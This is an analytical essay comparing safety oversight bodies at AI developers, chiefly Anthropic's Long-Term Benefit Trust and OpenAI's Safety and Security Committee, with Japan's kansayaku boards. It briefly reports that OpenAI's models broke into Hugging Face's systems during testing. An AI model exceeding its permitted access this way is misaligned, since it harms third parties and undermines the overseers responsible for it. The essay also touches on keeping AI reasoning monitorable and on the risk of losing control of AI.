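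Management can stop a release when the chief executive agrees. On November 30, 2026, less than two weeks after Anthropic sold shares to the public, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. The pause was meant to let safety and security measures keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. This is good evidence that executives sometimes choose caution when it costs them money, but it doesn't show what would happen if the chief executive wanted to release a model and the Responsible Scaling Officer did not.

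### Committees of the board

Directors have a stronger position than managers because the chief executive answers to them. A board can refuse to approve a release and, as a last resort, replace the chief executive.

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. In October 2026 its members were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). Neither comes from Anthropic's management. With two members, the committee is below the minimum size allowed for a kansayaku board or an American audit committee. Neither member is an AI researcher, but Narasimhan has experience satisfying safety regulators. When Anthropic announced his appointment, it noted that he had overseen the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines.

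The full board can sometimes block a decision to proceed. In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic committed to publishing reports on the risks of its models. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the board must approve the report if the decision to go ahead depends partly on a "marginal" risk assessment, which estimates how much risk the company adds to what other developers are already creating. Directors should examine these assessments closely, because every developer in a race can argue that it adds little risk. But GovAI describes board approval as a special case, not the normal route to a release.

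Anthropic's nominating and governance committee is closer to management. Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts "controlled companies", and Anthropic qualifies because a trust elects most of its board. KSL reports that Anthropic has used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee. The trust's power to elect directors was meant to make the board more independent, but it has also allowed an executive to help choose board candidates.

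OpenAI also has a board committee for safety, and at Naver the board or its risk management committee makes the final decision on risk. Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, are listed companies with audit committees of independent directors who could take on safety oversight. The reviewers concluded that chief executives at most of the twelve developers kept a lot of discretion over whether to proceed.

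### A trust that elects the board

SaferAI found only one clear example of an oversight body outside the board, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust holds a single special share that brings no profits. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before selling shares to the public, this share generally lets the Trust elect and remove a majority of the directors, or four of the seven. Shareholders elect the other three, but a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders has 50.1% of the votes, so in practice the founders choose them.

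Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors by majority vote, after giving notice to the board's nominating and governance committee (Zinner, *Anthropic After the IPO*, 2026). Trustees serve one-year terms and can renew them without limit. When Anthropic announced a new trustee, it described the selection as made "in consultation with Anthropic". Management therefore hears about candidates in advance, and Anthropic's president sits on the committee that receives the notice, but management apparently has no veto. This is almost the reverse of the usual practice in Japan, where management finds a candidate and the kansayaku consent.

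There are four trustees and one empty seat. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists them:

- Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative.
- Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank.
- Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve.
- Christopher Stubbs, a physicist at Harvard.

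The trustees came from outside the company, and Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the arrangements are meant to insulate them from any financial interest in it.

Since April 2026, Anthropic has had to brief the trustees regularly. They can also ask for an external review of a risk report. The company chooses the reviewer, subject to the trustees' approval, whereas a kansayaku could hire an expert without asking permission.

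The Trust has little direct control over releases. Both the Trust and the board must approve a risk report that relies on a marginal risk assessment. Otherwise the Trust acts mainly through advice and the directors it elects. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the company's filing explicitly denies the trustees any authority over strategy or daily management.

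### Does the Trust have real power?

The best argument that the Trust has real power is that investors cannot vote it away by themselves. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous loops (2026), reports that before the share sale, the company's charter allowed the Trust's special share to become ordinary stock only if the Trust agreed. That share also has no expiry date, whereas the founders' share disappears if fewer than three founders remain in their joint company for 90 days. The Trust could then become the most powerful body in Anthropic.

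According to Loops, the company also had to notify the trustees before certain major actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, which gives them a chance to intervene through their directors. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated Wall Street Journal article, goes further and describes the Trust as able to block important decisions. The trustees also have some access to the public, since Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) ends with their commentary.

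Sceptics doubt that the Trust could win a serious conflict. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the company's filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Employees have their own class of shares, which carries votes on only a few matters. Management would need the employees' support, and they might well side with the trustees in a dispute about safety. But many employees also own stock, and a delayed release could cost them money.

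In early October, the agreement that governs the Trust was still secret, as was a separate voting agreement to which the Trust appeared to be a party. Loops suggested that the first might let a large majority of shareholders dissolve the Trust and that the second might restrict which directors it could appoint. Outsiders had no way to check these guesses, whereas anyone can read the rules on removing a kansayaku in a public statute.

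The Trust has also been slow to use its main power, which is to appoint directors. Narasimhan's appointment in April 2026 gave Trust-elected directors a majority on the board. Jay Kreps, another director elected by the Trust, resigned in May, and his seat was still empty on October 7. That left three directors elected by the Trust and three by shareholders, with the chief executive normally entitled to break a tie. The Trust went more than four months without the majority it was entitled to, which it could have restored by filling the seat.

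Mowshowitz also considers the Trust a good governance body but "not an AI safety body". None of the four trustees is known mainly for work on AI safety. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and former trustee, left in April 2024 to work for the US government's AI Safety Institute. Jason Matheny had stepped down a few months earlier to avoid possible conflicts with the RAND Corporation's work, as *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* records.

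*Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left the Trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests that Cuéllar was lenient as a trustee. But rules against owning stock do little to keep trustees independent if they can expect a well-paid job from the company, like kansayaku who hope to become advisers. A waiting period before former trustees could join the company would reduce this problem.

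On balance, the Trust has power over who governs Anthropic but little over any particular release. Replacing directors is a drastic response to a disagreement about one model, and the model might already be public by the time new directors took their seats. A kansayaku has smaller powers that are easier to use, such as demanding a document or forcing the directors to meet. The trustees may still have influence if executives believe they would remove a director over a safety decision.

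### What the law requires

American law mostly regulates what developers disclose. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. The framework must cover their own use of models as well as releases, and describe the internal governance that ensures they follow it. The law does not require a safety committee, an internal auditor or an independent director.

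Under SB 53, a developer that violates its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation. Skipping a promised test may therefore be illegal as well as unwise, which would let a safety overseer object to it on legal grounds, as kansayaku can when they audit legality. However, developers write the promises themselves. SaferAI found that most of them used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about important steps, including pauses in development, and that it remains unclear what would count as a violation.

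The California law also protects employees who assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the authorities, or a manager who can investigate, about a substantial danger. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for reports, give monthly updates to each person who uses it, and share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. They do not have to share a report with an officer or director accused in it, a safeguard that Daio Paper's hotline lacked.

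New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, also relies on published frameworks and incident reports. It has no comparable section on employees who raise concerns, so those employees depend on the state's general labour law.

The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, is more specific about internal structure. Signatories agree to decide who oversees the gravest risks, who manages them, who supports and monitors that work, and who provides assurance that it is adequate. Oversight belongs to the board in its supervisory capacity or to another suitable independent body. Campos and colleagues propose a similar model, with an owner for each risk, oversight by the board, and auditors shielded from pressure by their peers. Signatories are also expected not to retaliate against workers who give the authorities information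 about these risks. Meta refused to sign the Code in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

None of these rules gives shareholders, employees or the public a say in choosing the overseers. A developer could follow all the rules and still let its chief executive appoint most of the overseers.

### Comparison with the kansayaku

No developer set out to copy the kansayaku, so a feature missing from the table doesn't mean that a developer broke a commitment. The entries for Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI reflect what they had published by 2025. Some of the bodies have broad access to information, and directors have a vote, which kansayaku lack. The rarest feature is the right of a single member to act when colleagues don't want to. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer comes closest to having this right, but is an employee.

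| Body | Separate election | Attendance at the board | Right to investigate | Right to act alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kansayaku board | Yes, by shareholders | Yes, without a vote | Yes | Yes, for most powers |
| Anthropic: Long-Term Benefit Trust | No, trustees choose their successors | Unclear | Partial: briefings and external reviews | Unclear; appointments need a majority |
| Anthropic: safety and risk committee | Partial: the Trust elects some directors separately | Yes, with a vote | Unclear | Unclear |
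| Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Officer | No | Unclear | Partial: oversees the policy and receives staff reports | Partial: shares decisions with the chief executive |
| Google DeepMind: internal councils | No | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Microsoft: chief responsible AI officer | No | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Meta: leadership team | No | Unclear | Takes part in decisions, with no separate right described | Unclear |
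| xAI | No oversight body described | – | – | – |

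## How close does OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee come to a kansayaku board?

SaferAI's reviewers rated OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) far above Anthropic's board committee on risk. The SSC can stop a model's release without going to court, a power kansayaku don't have over any product. But when the SSC started in 2024, most of its members were executives, and outsiders still know little about how it uses its powers.

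### From executives to outside directors

OpenAI's board created the committee on May 28, 2024, shortly after Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, the two leaders of a team working on safeguards, left the company. According to IT Brew's *OpenAI’s new safety board is mostly OpenAI executives* (2024), OpenAI reportedly disbanded their team, and Leike complained that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products".

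OpenAI (2024) announced that four directors would lead the new committee: Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and the chief executive, Sam Altman. The other five members were OpenAI's chief scientist and its heads of preparedness, safety systems, alignment science and security. Counting Altman, six of the nine members worked for the company. Paul Nakasone, a retired general, joined the committee in June when he became a director.

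The committee's first task was to evaluate and further develop OpenAI's safety processes over 90 days, so members who ran those processes were reviewing their own work. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and Altman sat on both. The group was poorly suited to overseeing management, though it could be quite useful as a management committee because its members knew the technology and could fix problems in their own departments.

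OpenAI changed the committee less than four months later. Altman left, and Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. D'Angelo, Seligman and Nakasone stayed on. The committee also gained the authority to supervise safety evaluations and delay launches, according to *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board* (Morris, 2024). None of the four was an OpenAI executive. Japanese legislators took much longer to make similar changes and did not go as far.

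### The agreements with two states

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later added a business under the nonprofit's control. It wanted to restructure to raise money more easily, but needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, not to object. Its first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) credits pressure from the two attorneys general for the change of plan. Under the final arrangement, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls a new public benefit corporation (PBC), OpenAI Group PBC. A PBC has a stated public purpose as well as a duty to its shareholders.

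OpenAI made its promises in a memorandum of understanding with the California Attorney General dated October 27, 2025. The SSC is a committee of the Foundation's board, not the company's. Its chair cannot be a director of the company but may observe all meetings of the company's board and its committees. The chair also receives the same regular information as the company's directors, along with any further information they get on safety and security.

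The memorandum also requires a contract that gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The SSC can demand safeguards and halt a release, even if the model is within the risk thresholds in OpenAI's rules. When the company's directors deal with safety and security, they may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not shareholders' profits.

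Kolter told the Associated Press that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*). They therefore probably matter mainly because they make those powers harder to remove. Before the agreements, the board that had created the committee could presumably have weakened it without telling anyone. Now the Foundation must notify California's attorney general before it materially changes the committee's authority. Neither side can end the agreement alone, and a court in San Francisco resolves disputes about it. However, the notice requirement covers only the committee's authority, so the Foundation could apparently replace the committee's members without giving notice.

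### Stronger and weaker than a kansayaku

| | Kansayaku board | SSC |
|---|---|---|
| Whom members must serve | The company | OpenAI's mission and the public |
| Who chooses members | Shareholders, usually from management's candidates | Apparently the Foundation's board |
| Attendance at the company's board | All members, without a vote | The chair, without a vote; some other members are voting directors |
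| Information | Can demand a report from any employee | The chair receives what the company's directors receive |
| Stopping a decision | By court order, if it is unlawful and could seriously harm the company | By the committee's own decision, for model releases |
| Suing a director | Yes | No known right |
| Acting alone | Yes, for most powers | No known right |
| Full-time member | At least one | Apparently none |
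| Where the powers are set out | Public statute | Public agreement, plus an unpublished contract and board resolution |

The SSC's greatest advantage is that it can halt a release itself, whereas a kansayaku has to persuade a judge. Executives who disagree have to convince the committee. The SSC can also go beyond a legality audit and object to a release that follows every rule. This suits AI safety better, since the rules may not cover what a new model can do.

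The SSC also avoids a basic problem with applying the kansayaku model to AI, since kansayaku protect the company, while the Foundation's directors owe their duties to its mission and to the public. If a release would profit OpenAI but endanger everyone else, SSC members have a duty to consider the danger.

Shareholders elect kansayaku, but nobody outside OpenAI elects the SSC. Altman, the chief executive, left the committee but stayed on the Foundation's board, so he may still have a vote on who joins the committee. Management also has a great deal of influence over who becomes a kansayaku, but it must at least submit its candidates to shareholders, who can reject them. An attorney general has no comparable right to reject a candidate for the SSC.

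The chair's right to information covers only what the company's directors receive. This is a serious gap, because if executives keep something from the directors, the chair may not hear of it either. A kansayaku can question an engineer directly. The SSC may be able to do this through another part of the memorandum, which gives the Foundation reasonable access to the company's employees and resources at no charge. If the Foundation and the company disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. These terms are at least as generous as the Japanese rule on paying for a kansayaku's investigations, but the decision about what is reasonable belongs to the whole board, not to the SSC.

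Kolter's position is the closest to a kansayaku's, because Kolter attends the company's board without voting. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman are directors of both organisations. They can vote on a decision as directors of the company and then review it as members of the SSC. In this respect the SSC is more like a Japanese audit and supervisory committee, which has the same conflict.

A lone dissenter is also in a weaker position on the SSC than on a kansayaku board. A kansayaku who disagreed with the others could investigate and go to court alone under the individual-exercise rule. An SSC member who alone thought a model was too dangerous to release would presumably need a majority to stop it, because the memorandum gives the power to halt a release to the committee. If the dissenter were Kolter, he could still attend the company's meetings, but the memorandum describes a right to observe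 them and does not mention speaking.

The memorandum does not mention any right for the SSC to sue a director. The Foundation can remove the company's directors, which is a more powerful remedy than any kansayaku have. But nearly all of the Foundation's directors are also directors of the company, so they would mostly be voting on whether to remove themselves.

### Two formal delays

In November 2025 Kolter would not tell the Associated Press whether the SSC had ever halted a release or required changes, because its proceedings were confidential. Six months later he had to answer under oath in co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He testified that the committee had formally requested a delay twice. He said it had also delayed models many other times by asking for more information before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back.

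Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by lawyers from two advocacy groups that monitor OpenAI's restructuring, quotes this testimony and calls it encouraging. The SSC's record is better than that of the kansayaku at Olympus, who had serious doubts about an acquisition but did not ask for even a short delay. It also supports the argument that overseers can do useful work without a public fight. But nobody outside OpenAI knows which models the SSC delayed, for how long, or why. The lack of resistance could mean executives respect the committee, or that it has only asked for delays they could easily accept.

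On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Some OpenAI employees had noticed warning signs as early as May. Nobody has said publicly whether these employees or their managers told the SSC, or whether the committee had any part in the decisions that led to the incident. OpenAI said the SSC would oversee the investigation.

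Without that information, we cannot tell whether the SSC was unaware of the danger or knew and did nothing. Either way, the power to halt releases would not have prevented the incident, because OpenAI was still testing the models. The SSC is also supposed to oversee development, but OpenAI has not published the contract that gives the committee an approval right, or explained which actions count as "safety and security". Not For Private Gain points out that outsiders therefore do not know what the SSC is entitled to approve.

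California's attorney general is investigating the incident and could ask a court to enforce the memorandum, so the office has good reason to find out what the SSC knew. The SSC might also have to explain its own conduct, which would be awkward because it is overseeing the company's investigation.

### The same people on both boards

When Not For Private Gain published its report in September 2026, the Foundation had ten directors, and all except Kolter were also on the company's board. The company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers give annual training on directors' duties, which is supposed to help them keep the two roles apart. The training may remind directors that the mission comes first, but they will still hear about the company's commercial plans at one meeting and have to disregard them at the next.

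The report also lists six of the ten directors as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. One is D'Angelo, whose company Quora runs a chatbot platform that is a major OpenAI customer. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a website by critics of the restructuring, D'Angelo also owns shares in Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI. Neither tie proves that D'Angelo has been lenient, and some outside kansayaku have business ties too. But the Tokyo Stock Exchange has its own stricter test of independence, whereas OpenAI's company board decides for itself which relationships compromise a director's independence.

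The second criticism is that the SSC seems to have no staff. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, and those it has announced work mainly on grants and general operations. It still had no chief executive in September. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in the Musk case that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization". The question was whether the Foundation employs safety researchers, so the remark may sound more dismissive than Taylor intended. But the Foundation is supposed to oversee the company's safety decisions, and it needs people who can do that.

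The shortage of staff probably matters more for the SSC than for most kansayaku boards. Many kansayaku boards have no staff either, but their full-time member can read files and visit departments between meetings. The SSC's members are part-time directors with other jobs, and they oversee a company with unusually complicated technology.

### Paul Christiano's appointment

On September 9, 2026, after Not For Private Gain had written its report, Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the SSC. Christiano, an AI safety researcher and former trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, is not a director of the company but attends its board meetings as a non-voting observer. His appointment answered the critics, but OpenAI had already promised the attorneys general that it would appoint a second director serving only the Foundation by late October. In *OpenAI Report Card*, the critics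 accept that the appointment met this requirement but call it the bare minimum, because nine of the eleven directors still sit on both boards.

Christiano is also a former insider who, according to the OpenAI Foundation, led OpenAI's research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) from 2017 to 2021. Japan's ten-year rule would bar Christiano from serving as an outside kansayaku until 2031. But it would be hard to find somebody with comparable expertise who had never worked for a leading developer, and a five-year gap is much better than moving straight from management to the committee.

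Christiano does not seem to have taken the post to reassure the public. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, published the same day, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. Christiano put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years, and asked people to judge developers by behaviour they can verify from outside. A Japanese president would be unlikely to nominate a kansayaku who had such a low opinion of the company's risk management.

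If the other members have not changed, the SSC now has five members, and the two who do not vote on the company's board are still a minority. The SSC also still appears to have no full-time member, because Christiano remains an adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He stays out of the center's work on OpenAI and all of the center's model evaluations.

### The Safety Advisory Group and the Preparedness team

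Because the SSC is part-time, it depends on safety work by the company's employees. The most important group of these employees is the Safety Advisory Group, which is part of management. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's main safety framework, this group decides which threats the company should plan for, whether a model has crossed a capability threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. The SSC can reach a different conclusion, but it may have little evidence beyond what the group and other employees provide.

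The Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025, before the restructuring, and does not mention the division between the Foundation and the company or the SSC's power to halt a release. In May 2026, OpenAI published a shorter Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. Not For Private Gain considers it weaker, partly because it does not give the Safety Advisory Group the same responsibilities. OpenAI can be fined under SB 53 for breaking this second framework. An executive who bypassed the Safety Advisory Group might therefore break OpenAI's own policy without breaking the law. A kansayaku limited to a legality audit might have no strong objection to this, but the SSC could still object.

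The Financial Times reported that at the end of July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause a catastrophe, and divided the team's work among senior staff in existing teams. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) first repeated that report, then added a denial from an OpenAI spokesperson, who said that the team still existed and that the leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story.

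The two accounts may describe much the same arrangement, since both have specialists responsible for separate risks, but they differ on whether a single team still brings the work together. This matters for the SSC because a part-time committee would find it much easier to question one team with a complete view of the risks than several teams with partial ones. The memorandum protects the SSC's authority but does not prevent the company from reorganising the employees on whom the SSC relies, so management can affect oversight without changing the committee itself.

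### Three dismissals and a letter

By October 1, 2026, OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company told CBS an investigation had confirmed that the three mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures and broke the trust OpenAI's work required (CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*).

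The following week, the researchers sent a letter to the SSC, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. There seems to be no public description of the council's members or powers. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that they chose these recipients because all three have "oversight responsibility for safety at OpenAI" and the dismissals affected that responsibility. They worried that their former colleagues would now be afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts.

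Their accounts differ from OpenAI's. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. According to the letter, that job involved close communication with METR while the company was still working out its policies for such an investigation. Balesni was working with people at other companies on commitments to keep AI systems' reasoning possible to monitor. According to the letter, Balesni discussed this work with directors and senior executives as it went on, and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting, asked the company to remove that access, and accidentally opened a sensitive message before it did. Wang reported this within minutes. All three denied leaking a story about OpenAI's models to the press.

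OpenAI replied with an internal memo and a public statement (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). In the statement, OpenAI said the researchers had violated "clear policies" and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. The statement included no further details (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI also denied abandoning its safety commitments (NPR, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

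*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026) takes the researchers' side. It quotes Balesni as saying that OpenAI no longer trusted somebody who was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". Its three authors have worked inside an AI developer or help people who report wrongdoing at one, so they are not neutral, but they are right that OpenAI asked the public to trust its conclusion without publishing its evidence. The researchers have not proved their case either, and they may have broken confidentiality rules while honestly trying to make the company's models safer.

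A kansayaku could find out by demanding the investigation file and questioning the managers who made the decision. The SSC may have enough access to do the same, but neither the researchers nor the public has any right to know whether it did. The committee could also check Balesni's account fairly easily, since some of the directors it mentions may sit on the SSC or serve on the board with its members.

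The SSC has no staff of its own, so it needs employees who are willing to bring it bad news. SB 53's protections for safety employees would probably not cover discussions with an outside evaluator such as METR. The letter therefore asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside organisations. It also asked OpenAI to keep its promise to place outside assessors inside the company, which OpenAI began to do in November with METR and three other organisations (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Its third request was that OpenAI not make its models any harder to monitor.

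### The missing annual report

The memorandum requires the company to publish a report on progress towards its mission at least once a year. The restructuring took effect in late October 2025, so Not For Private Gain expected the first report around October 2026. As of early December, OpenAI does not seem to have published one. The company might argue that it still has time because the memorandum sets no exact date, but a full year has passed since the restructuring.

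Not For Private Gain calls for the report to explain when the SSC has used its powers, what staff and money it has, and how OpenAI informed it of the incidents that preceded the attack on Hugging Face. These are sensible requests, and OpenAI could answer most of them without revealing trade secrets. But the memorandum does not require this much detail, and it makes the company, not the SSC, responsible for the report. Kansayaku write their own annual report to shareholders, while the SSC has no comparable duty to report to the public. The fullest account of its work so far came from Kolter's testimony in a lawsuit.

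## Does choosing overseers from senior management undermine their independence?

Hideo Yamada moved straight from Olympus's board of directors to its kansayaku board and kept a fraud hidden. Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) five years after leaving the company, and publicly criticised the industry on the same day. How an overseer behaves depends on which ties to management remain, not just on a past job in management.

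### Ties that weaken an overseer

Former managers may have to review their own decisions. Suppose a developer's head of testing approves a weak test of whether a model can help somebody make a biological weapon, and joins the safety committee a month later. If an engineer then complains about the test, the new member would have to admit a serious mistake to agree. OpenAI's first safety committee, which consisted largely of executives, had this problem from the start.

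Overseers may also feel loyal to whoever appointed them. A manager whom the chief executive has promoted three times will probably find it hard to accuse the chief executive of recklessness. But outsiders can feel the same loyalty, such as a professor who is grateful for a committee seat with a good salary and interesting work.

An overseer who hopes to return to management, or to become a paid adviser, needs the executives' goodwill. This threat to independence is greatest for people in mid-career. For example, if a company uses its internal audit team to train future managers, the auditors may have to review the work of their next boss. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, describes staying independent of senior management as a constant challenge for internal auditors because executives often find informal ways to influence them. Schuett does not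 estimate how much the prospect of promotion changes what auditors report.

An overseer's financial ties to the developer are the easiest to measure. An overseer who holds $5 million of a developer's stock gains $500,000 if a release raises the share price by 10%. Long-serving managers at AI developers often hold much more stock than that, but few part-time outsiders do.

The hardest tie to detect is a shared way of seeing risk. People who have built something together get used to the same warning signs. An overseer who has no shares or ambitions and owes no one anything may still think a strange test result is normal, because colleagues have always treated it that way. That judgment is honest, so rules about conflicts of interest will not prevent it. People who move between rival AI developers may share this outlook too.

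### What a cooling-off period can do

A cooling-off period is a compulsory gap between working in management and overseeing it. Japan requires a long one, ten years, for outside kansayaku. A company can also require a gap before departing overseers take a management job.

| Tie to management | Gap before the oversight post | Gap after the oversight post | What else might help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing one's own decisions | Removes most of it | No effect | Standing aside from those reviews |
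| Loyalty to the appointer | Little effect if the same person still appoints | No effect | Having somebody else appoint |
| Hope of a later post | No effect | Removes much of it | Making the post a last job |
| Shares | No effect unless the person sells them | No effect | Requiring a sale |
| Shared view of risk | Weakens it slowly | No effect | Adding people from other fields |

The usual gap before the post therefore deals well with only one of the five ties. That tie mattered at Olympus, where even a short gap would have kept Yamada from joining the kansayaku board when he did. But a chief executive who wants a friendly overseer can wait for a former colleague to qualify, or choose a friend who never worked for the company.

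Long gaps also rule out people with recent experience of AI development. Anthropic was founded in 2021, so none of its former employees could yet pass Japan's ten-year test. Somebody who left a developer in 2016 would pass, but would have no inside experience of anything resembling today's models. A gap of a year or two might be a reasonable compromise. Developers replace their models so quickly that a returning manager would rarely have to review a release they had approved. If the committee reviewed a safety framework they had written, they could stand aside.

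### What insiders know

Insiders know where problems are likely to be. A former head of testing knows which tests the company always rushes, which results are sensitive to small changes, and which manager tends to leave bad news out of summaries. An outsider reading the same summaries may not think to ask about these things.

Employees may also talk more freely to insiders than to outsiders. An engineer might mention a worry to a former colleague over lunch but never send it to a retired general. Schuett similarly argues for letting internal auditors receive whistleblowers' reports, because confidentiality is less of an obstacle when the information stays inside the organisation. This matters if the information would be dangerous in the wrong hands. But the insider's advantage disappears if the engineer's worry is about one of the overseer's friends.

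The third argument is that there are too few qualified outsiders. Schuett notes that hardly anyone has expertise in both AI and internal audit, and suggests that developers hire some auditors and train them in AI, and hire some AI specialists and train them in auditing. A safety committee could also include both auditors and AI specialists, but it would still need to find AI specialists who do not work for a developer, own shares in one or hope to join one.

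These are good reasons to give insiders a role in oversight but weaker reasons to give them control of it, because a committee can question employees, hire former ones and demand documents without making any of these people members. Ordinary boards rarely have this much access. *The Role of Boards of Directors in Corporate Governance* (Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach, 2008) doubts that directors can realistically detect misconduct themselves, and describes them as dependent on outside auditors, regulators and sometimes the press.

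### Bargaining over the next director

A chief executive can end up with friendly overseers without breaking any rules. The economists Hermalin and Weisbach explained why in *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO* (1998). In their model, the directors and the chief executive negotiate over who will fill a board vacancy, and the chief executive's bargaining power comes from seeming better than any likely replacement.

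*Internal Promotion and the Effect of Board Monitoring* (Sato 2010) models how a board decides whether to keep its chief executive. The board does not know whether the chief executive is able, but it believes the odds are better than even because the chief executive has survived a trial period. An untested replacement has even odds. The chief executive and the current directors first agree on a salary and a new director. The new board then investigates, with probability *p* of learning something useful. It replaces the chief executive if the news is bad, and keeps the chief executive if the news is good or if it learns nothing.

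Investigating is unpleasant, and more so for directors who are close to the chief executive. The model represents this closeness by a number, *k*, which multiplies the unpleasantness. For example, suppose that useful information is worth 0.6 to the board, and that the unpleasantness of investigating is *kp*²/2, where *p* is the chance of learning something useful. The board does best by choosing *p* = 0.6/*k*. That chance is 60% if *k* is 1, but falls to 30% if appointing someone closer to the chief executive raises *k* to 2.

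*CEO Power and Board Dynamics* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) explains why a board becomes less independent the longer a chief executive succeeds. A chief executive who values job security will accept lower pay in return for a friendlier director, and directors agree to this trade with a successful chief executive because they have more to lose if that person leaves. At an AI developer, oversight would then be weakest after a run of popular releases, when nobody much wants a delay and the models are more powerful than before.

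*CEO-Board Dynamics*, a study of American companies from 1920 to 2011, found that boards became more independent when a new chief executive arrived and less independent during that person's tenure, especially after good results. But the effect of tenure was small in economic terms, so bargaining probably happens, but other factors must determine much of a board's membership.

Sato adapts the model to Japan and concludes that directors who might succeed the chief executive should investigate more thoroughly than outsiders, because one of them gets the job if the investigation goes badly for the incumbent. When outsiders dismiss a chief executive, more of the benefit goes to a newcomer. Sato suggests that Japanese boards nonetheless monitored weakly in practice because lifetime employment creates strong friendships, so *k* starts high.

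This argument does little to ease concerns about the independence of inside kansayaku. They have the same friendships as the directors, but most are near the end of their careers and seldom return to management, so they would gain nothing by bringing down the president.

### When a friendly board learns more

Managers may tell a strict overseer less. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2005) models a board that both advises the chief executive and monitors the chief executive's decisions. The chief executive wants the advice, which is better if the board knows the facts, but an informed board is also more likely to overrule a project. The chief executive therefore has to decide whether better advice is worth a greater risk of losing control.

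The model measures the board's independence, *I*, on a scale from 0 to 1. More independent boards monitor harder. The chief executive shares information only if

*I* ≤ (*V*₀ − *V*₁) / [*V*₁ × (*b* − *V*₁)].

Here *V*₀ is the chief executive's uncertainty about a project without useful advice, *V*₁ is the uncertainty left after good advice, and *b* is how much the chief executive values being in control. The top of the fraction is the benefit of advice, and the bottom reflects what the chief executive loses from closer monitoring. If *b* is no greater than *V*₁, the chief executive always shares.

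With *V*₀ at 0.08 and *V*₁ at 0.02, the chief executive will talk openly to a board with independence of up to about 0.75 if *b* is 4, but only up to about 0.38 if *b* is 8. Shareholders may then prefer a friendlier board, because a strict board that knows nothing can neither advise nor monitor well.

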